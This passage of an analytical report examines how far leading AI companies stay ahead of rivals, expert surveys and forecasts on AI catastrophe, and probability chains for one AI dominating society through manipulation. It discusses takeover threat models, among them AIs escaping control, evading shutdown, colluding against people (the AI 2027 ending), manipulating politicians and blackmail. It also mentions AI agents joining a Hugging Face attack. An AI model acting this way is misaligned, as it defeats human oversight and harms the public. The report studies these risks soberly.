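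The research organisation Epoch AI builds the index from models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics or programming. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore estimates what score a model of a given general ability would get on each benchmark, and uses these estimates to put all the models on one scale. It can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

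The ECI's scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could just as well have set them at 30 and 50. Percentage gaps between scores therefore depend on the choice of scale. A model at 160 is 6% above a model at 151, but on the alternative scale the same two models would score 60 and 51, a gap of 18%. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reasons that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" market. He may be right about the market, but those percentages mean little if they come from dividing one index score by another. It is safer to measure the lead by how long rivals took to catch up.

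### Changes at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, a little over three months according to Epoch AI.

These figures make the race look more open than it was, because a model can lose the top spot to the same company's next model. This happened in 8 of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026. It held the top spot for 596 of the 635 days before Anthropic took it, and Google held it for the other 39, in stretches of 16 and 23 days.

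For Premise 1, a better measure is how long a rival company needed to overtake each leading model. The dates and scores in the same list give these times for OpenAI's main models:

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to score higher | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
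| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The usual lead was therefore three to four months rather than seven weeks. The figure for o3 overstates its lead, since xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score after 84 days. None of these leads is precise, because scores near the top are uncertain by plus or minus two or three points, or about two months of progress. But every lead in the table lasted less than a year, and the most recent was the shortest.

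The lead has probably continued to pass between companies. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one company to another. Epoch's own list has nine up to June 2026, so there may have been three more since then. In November, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic published results from a programming test on which its new Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Companies tend to publish results that make their own products look good, but even in these results OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

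### How fast the whole field moves

Epoch AI measured growth by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI got a similar result in an analysis with a different starting date and dividing line, which found that progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

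When the record grows along a straight line, a company that stays four months behind the leader also stays about 5 points behind. If one company's AI began to improve itself much faster and the company released the results, the record would rise above the line. The line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. Globaia gives the current record as 174, which is high but within that range.

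### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind the best ones shows roughly how long the leading companies can keep a capability to themselves. Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the record-holder was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

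The test for "clearly better" is generous to the open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap was also 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so four months is probably too low. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on the public ones.

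The lag also depends heavily on the test. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then one of the best open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the model's lag on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and AISI compared the model's hacking ability with that of closed models. The last row of the table uses Epoch's scores.

| Test | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
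|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's longer hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

AISI had found a larger gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

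A system half a year behind the leader can still be dangerous. Software companies sometimes publish the code of a security fix before their users receive it, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Neither a leading company nor an AI that escapes from it is therefore likely to remain the only one with a powerful hacking tool for long.

### What a lead of four months is worth

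METR measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Globaia estimates that this length doubles about every four months. If growth is steady, the leader's task length is 2^(lead / doubling time) times the follower's. With a four-month lead, the leader's AI can do two-day tasks when the follower's can do one-day tasks. With a seven-month lead, the leader's tasks are about 3.4 times as long.

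That is a commercial advantage, but it falls far short of the ability to dominate everyone else. Task length is also only one measure of capability, and METR's tasks are mostly in software.

The same lead would give little advantage in persuasion. According to Globaia, AI computing power grows fivefold a year. If training compute grows at that rate, it increases by a factor of about 1.7 in four months. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured in conversations, that increase would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the persuasive effect. A company that discovered a better training method could get several points ahead for a time, but it might not be the leader in general capability.

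### AI's share of AI research

People were still directing most of the research in all of these records, but this is changing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so nobody outside has confirmed the figure. Anthropic also said that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

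These two findings are compatible because Claude may have taken over the easier work first, or the researchers may have spent the time they saved waiting for experiments to finish. Either way, the share of research that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the next discovery.

Two other figures from the companies have the same weakness, because a company could reach both by having AI write a lot of code that nobody needed before. StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* repeats Anthropic's claim that AI now writes more than 90% of its code, with engineers supervising. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month by October 2026, according to *Luke Emberson*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's findings.

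Outside tests suggest that AI systems still have serious weaknesses as researchers. The best model scored only 35% in September on five tasks in autonomous AI research, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described an experiment in which models played a complex board game repeatedly but showed little sign of learning from experience. An AI that did not learn from failed experiments would need a lot of help to do research.

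A newer estimate is higher. METR has suggested, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's rate of progress, according to *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report by Denar.mk on the company's November releases.

Suppose this is right, and the leader doubles its pace when it is four months ahead. The follower takes four months to reach the level the leader had at that moment, and then doubles its own pace. During those four months, the leader makes eight months of ordinary progress. Its lead therefore grows from four months of ordinary progress to eight, and the ratio of its task length to the follower's rises from 2 to 4. After that, both move at the faster pace and the ratio stays at 4.

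If the follower never sped up, the leader would be 16 months of ordinary progress ahead after one year, and the ratio would be 16. So one doubling of pace is not enough for Premise 1 if rivals get the same doubling soon afterwards. The leader would need either to keep its methods secret or to speed up repeatedly, each time before the follower had matched its last speedup.

### Models that the public cannot test

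Public rankings leave out models that outsiders cannot test, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests about hacking and biology, which an earlier model answers instead.

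When a product passes some tasks to an older model, its ranking measures a mixture of the two models. The older model answered about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Commercial testers could not evaluate the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, although AISI used it in July. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was better at cybersecurity than any other model in the world.

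The restricted models may not be far ahead of the public ones, though. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5, a cheaper model the company recommends for everyday work. On its other tests, the two were about equal, according to Mediasat.

Models that a company keeps entirely to itself, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, are a bigger uncertainty. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an important conjecture about quantum computing. According to Denar.mk, Anthropic would not say whether this was Fable 5.2, which it released the same day.

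The effect of secrecy on the lead is simple to calculate if one knows how long each company waits before releasing a model:

private lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lead is four months. If the leader waits six months to release its model and the follower releases at once, the private lead is ten months. At the current doubling time, the leader's unreleased model could then do tasks nearly six times as long as the follower's. If both companies wait equally long, the public lead matches the private one. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so the true lead could be well above four months.

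A company can also use a secret lead to help others defend themselves. Anthropic let selected partners use an early Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before the public had access to anything similar. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before that model's release. Each fix leaves the leading AI one fewer weakness to exploit, so such sharing makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely.

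### Computing power

A company behind the leader can copy its ideas or hire the people who had them, but it still needs its own data centres. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

A lag in months compares single models, so it does not measure this difference. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a prototype operating system. A company with an equally capable model but a tenth of the chips would need 80 days for the same job. Users of an open-weight model that is only four months behind could therefore be much further behind in the total work they can do.

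But several companies own these computers, and they are often rivals. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google also sells competing models. An AI company that runs its models on other companies' machines would find it hard to dominate them, since the owners could cut it off. This arrangement makes it likely that a few companies will stay ahead of everyone else, but not that one of them will stay far ahead of the others. A government could change this quickly by taking over all the data centres in its country.

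### Reach without a lead in capability

An AI can influence a large part of society without being cleverer than its competitors. One company's assistant has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If it changed the minds of 1% of them about something, that would be 12 million people, and a model ranked fifth on the index could do that just as well as the one ranked first. Mythos 5.2, by contrast, can influence few people this way because hardly anyone can talk to it.

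Reach also tends to last longer than a lead in capability. In the early 2000s, about nine in ten web users used Internet Explorer, mainly because it came with Windows, and better browsers took years to replace it. People have an even stronger reason to stay with an assistant that remembers two years of their conversations.

This weakens the reply that many AIs will keep one another in check, because a competing assistant can correct a falsehood only for people who consult it. Twenty equally capable models would provide little protection against manipulation if most people used just one of them.

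Popularity also makes manipulation easier to detect, because researchers and journalists can ask a popular assistant the same question thousands of times and publish any slant they find. A crude attempt to influence an election would probably be exposed this way, but a slight bias on a subject that nobody thought to test might not. Reach also gives an AI influence only if something makes its copies push in the same direction.

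The company's executives could do that by changing the assistant's instructions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that whoever fully controls superintelligent AIs could seize total power. His argument is strongest if the AI does exactly what it is told, like the employee LeCun hopes for, so it does not require an AI with aims of its own.

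At present an executive who tried to seize power would need the help of many engineers, any of whom could refuse, resign or tell a reporter. As AI takes over more of the companies' research, fewer people will be able to do that. But if rival companies were still only three or four months behind, the executive would have to seize power before they had equally good AIs, and could not be sure how good their unreleased ones already were.

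## Surveys and forecasts: what experts and forecasters expect

The organisations that run the large surveys on AI risk have not asked how likely it is that one AI will come to dominate society by manipulating people. They ask about broader outcomes, such as human extinction, or about one part of the argument, such as how fast AI will improve. Some of the broader answers can still set an upper limit. An AI that ruled people permanently through manipulation would have disempowered them, so someone who gives a 10% chance to AI destroying or permanently disempowering humanity should give this scenario at most 10%. A forecast of mass deaths sets no such limit, because an AI could rule people without killing them.

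### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences the year before. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts published its analysis of 1,580 of the replies in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

For the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

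The question sets no date and does not distinguish one AI from many, or manipulation from weapons. A respondent who expects a human dictator to use AI to rule the world could also give a high answer.

The results also depend on who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many unworried researchers refuse for the same reason, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts also thinks its 2024 survey reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Answers can differ widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that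 the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a similar question before the event.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2061 in 2016. But when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain it. Researchers this inconsistent about dates may not have precise views about extinction either.

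*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this policy whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

### Questions about takeoff, power and manipulation

A few survey questions relate more closely to the five premises. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the median researcher gave an argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate was 60% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of matching them at every task. A takeoff within 30 years could be either fast or slow, so this answer gives little support to Premise 1.

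*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI would gradually become able to develop AI on its own, but disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Their most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress behind closed doors. Both worries concern one project getting ahead, but the power could end up with the people who run the project rather than with the AI.

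DailyAI reports that over 70% of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were concerned about AI being used to manipulate public opinion. This figure does not measure how likely they thought such manipulation was, and a researcher could worry about people using AI for propaganda without expecting an AI to dominate society.

Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in late 2025. When the experts named their top three, 23.5% included the centralisation of power and 22.1% included disinformation and influence, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. The experts thought that centralisation of power would have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if society took cost-effective precautions. But in this study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths,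 $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a wave of fraud could count because of its losses even if no AI gained control of anything.

### The 2026 panel and the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts on AI, as well as "superforecasters", who have done unusually well at predicting events over short periods. In May and June 2026 it asked both groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. The median answers come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and, for forecasts that made no assumption about progress, from Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's report.

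| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, which is close to superintelligence. Even then, the median expert thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will not cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people this century. But an AI could take control without killing that many people, so this forecast doesn't measure the chance that people will stay in charge.

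These figures look much lower than those of the MIT study, mainly because the threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%.

Two other questions concerned power and deception. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that by 2040 two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states mentioned better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, which human governments would use. The experts also expected Americans to report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.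 Many cited deepfakes and messages written for each victim. They therefore expect AI to help criminals manipulate many people, but the question did not cover an AI that wants to govern.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the same kind of catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers made predictions, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. The institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 2.13%. In 2026, the superforecasters' figure was almost the same, at 2.4%, despite four years of rapid progress in AI. The experts' figure was less than half what it had been in 2022, but the 2026 panel included economists and other specialists who may never have been as worried, so the drop does not show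 that AI experts had become less worried.

### Why worried and unworried forecasters disagree

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people who had heard the same arguments still disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover, as 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

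The two groups discussed their reasons for weeks, but neither moved far towards the other. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to such a question to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

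The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as causing a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong. The rest came largely from different general views of how the world works. The sceptics thought that large changes usually take a long time and that predicting an unprecedented disaster requires very good evidence. The worried participants were more willing to rely on an argument about what a new kind of agent would do.

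The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so their median forecasts do not show what typical experts think. But the study suggests that the persuasion experiments will not settle the argument soon. A sceptic can accept that AI out-argues champion debaters and still expect institutions to adapt over decades, while a worried forecaster expects the next system to arrive before institutions have adapted.

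### Named estimates

Geoffrey Hinton has given similar numbers for different outcomes. In December 2024 he put the risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported that in April 2025 he gave the same range for AI eventually taking control. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said nobody knew how to estimate the risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". He listed this alongside engineered viruses and cyberattacks,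 so the 10% is not his estimate for manipulation alone.

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. Both spoke in interviews published by Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated a more than 90% chance that a race to build AI as capable as people would end in a loss of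 control.

In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. In the Hinton Lectures that November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" and said it would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Because the second estimate assumes that companies take no extra care, it does not mean that he had raised his first. He also said that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to calculate it.

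He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. This definition doesn't require a single AI or manipulation, though he expects manipulation to play a part. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the dangers he described include manipulation campaigns, cyberattacks, new weapons and control of robots.

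LeCun, by contrast, expects people to remain in control of AIs smarter than they are. He and Hinton shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so a difference in technical expertise does not explain why they disagree.

The estimates are not independent, either. Hinton's wording on the BBC suggests he was commenting on a figure someone had given him. In November he called Christiano's short timescale "terrifying" and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it. If well-known researchers adopt one another's numbers, several estimates of about 10% are weaker evidence than if each researcher had worked one out alone.

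### How the short-term forecasts have done

By 2025 the institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the experts gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

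These people have overestimated other technologies. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than the machines did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

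The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and the long-term risk they expected. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI therefore don't show that the worried experts are right about catastrophe, and the superforecasters' general reputation for accuracy isn't a good reason to prefer their low estimates. The 38 questions used to measure accuracy may be too few to reveal a weak correlation, but many more will have answers in 2030.

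The 2026 panel is having similar trouble forecasting AI's progress. In April and May, the institute asked what METR's measure of task length would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the increase expected by December had appeared less than three weeks after the survey opened, although the model must have existed for some time before METR published its result.

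According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition requires an AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues and costs no more than five times as much. Fast progress on software tasks makes 2050 look late, but the date could still be right because other occupations may be much harder to automate.

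The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% overall and 10% if progress is rapid. Someone who thinks they keep underestimating progress has a reason to move from 5% towards 10%. But the benchmark results cannot show whether 10% is right for a world with rapid progress.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-writers published in April 2025, is much more specific than a survey. It describes an American company whose AI takes over AI research in 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the American AI wins politicians' trust and then makes a deal with the Chinese AI against people's interests.

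The writers compared their scenario with the events of 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described. At that pace, counting from publication, the events they set at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This was their assessment of their own scenario, and it could cover only things like benchmark scores and company finances. The manipulation of politicians and the deal between the AIs come later in the story, so they can't be checked yet.

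## Methods: how the parts are combined into a judgement of risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each one a probability. This shows which parts of the argument Carlsmith doubts, which a single forecast such as "10% by 2100" would not. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

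### Carlsmith's six claims

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build powerful AIs that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
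| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability in the middle column is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier claims are true. The chance that two claims are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

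so Carlsmith could multiply down the column, which gave him about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He did not consider these numbers precise. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The steps are more useful than the total, because a reader who disagrees with one can change it. Someone who expects it to be easy to build AIs that don't seek power might replace the 40% in the third row with 10%, which would lower the total to about 1.3%.

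Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many AIs would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim might deserve a probability of 95%, but the argument depends on the last one, and using 95% for that claim would make the overall risk estimate far too high.

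Thorstad also doubts that training will give AIs goals bad enough for this. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack might be unethical but still joined in.

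Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that both sides should pay more attention to the goals future AIs are likely to have. If developers will only ever produce AIs with a few kinds of goals, it matters little whether power would help with most imaginable goals. The paper advises readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, not that it is certain or even very probable.

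### Numbers for the five premises

The same method works for the claim that one AI will dominate society by manipulating people. The percentages below are invented, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Probabilities for Premises 1 to 5 | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 60% each | 8% |
| 90% each | 59% |
| 60% for Premise 1, then 90% each | 39% |

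If five premises are independent and each is 60% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 8%. That calculation doesn't work here, because the truth of one premise changes how likely the others are. If one AI is far ahead of all the rest, for example, it is more likely to be an extraordinary manipulator, and other systems are less likely to stop it.

The third row allows for this, and it may describe the same person's opinions. Suppose she gives Premise 1 a 60% chance, and thinks Premise 2 is 90% likely if Premise 1 is true but only 15% likely if it is false. Her overall probability for Premise 2 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, which is 60%. She can give each premise a 60% chance on its own and still be committed to 39% for all five together. Five separate estimates of 60% are compatible with any joint probability from 0% to 60%, depending on how the premises are connected.

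### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to less than 2%. After Trump had got through four of them, the method implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump was clearly stronger than Silver had thought, so the last two stages should have looked easier as well.

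People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, even when these are right. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, the market price in late March was consistent with roughly an 80% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Someone who thinks such figures are overconfident can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If we divide an ordinary flight into 20 stages and give each a 90% chance of going well, we get only a 12% chance that the passengers arrive.

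A version of this problem affects the argument that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls these chances checkpoints. People could decide not to build the AI, refuse it weapons, keep control of the resources it needs, or switch it off. If the checkpoints were independent, an AI would be unlikely to get past them all. But an AI that had talked its way past the first two would probably be good at talking its way past the rest.

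Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would work, because it could copy itself, break into computer systems and manipulate the people meant to stop it. Since they count manipulation as part of superintelligence, their reply is weaker against an AI that is superhuman only at programming. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build one at all, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that companies would act responsibly when more was at stake, but an incident in which people lost control of an AI might change the companies' minds.

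Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. People who don't break the argument into stages may overestimate the risk, because a detailed story feels more likely than its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break could also have happened without an invasion. Similarly, each detail added to a story in which an AI flatters a lonely engineer, escapes through his laptop and blackmails a senator makes the story less probable, even though it makes it more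 convincing.

Carlsmith knew about both dangers. He also calculated his estimate using only three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and then in reverse, by estimating how likely things were to go well. The answers agreed, but he had chosen the numbers to be consistent, so this was not an independent test. A more informative test would be to write down a probability for the conclusion before looking at the steps, then compare it with the probability calculated from them.

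The conclusion can also come true in ways the chain leaves out, so if Carlsmith's probabilities are right, his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He thought it reasonable to add a percentage point or two to account for these other ways.

Another variation replaces each single number with a range. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not to be under 3%. Results like these depend on how one averages. Suppose I think a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The ordinary average is 15.5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 5.5%. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter objected to placing too much confidence in the geometric mean, and the person who replied conceded that there was a reasonable case for ordinary averages. For one person deciding what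 to do, the ordinary average is the right one. If a coin toss decides whether I draw from a bag with 1% black balls or one with 30%, my chance of drawing a black ball is 15.5%.

### One way of losing control among several

Carlsmith's argument is about whether people as a whole lose power, to one AI or to many. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with people, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Bales and colleagues add that AIs could gain power through their numbers, or because people voluntarily gave it to them. The table shows what several routes to power require.

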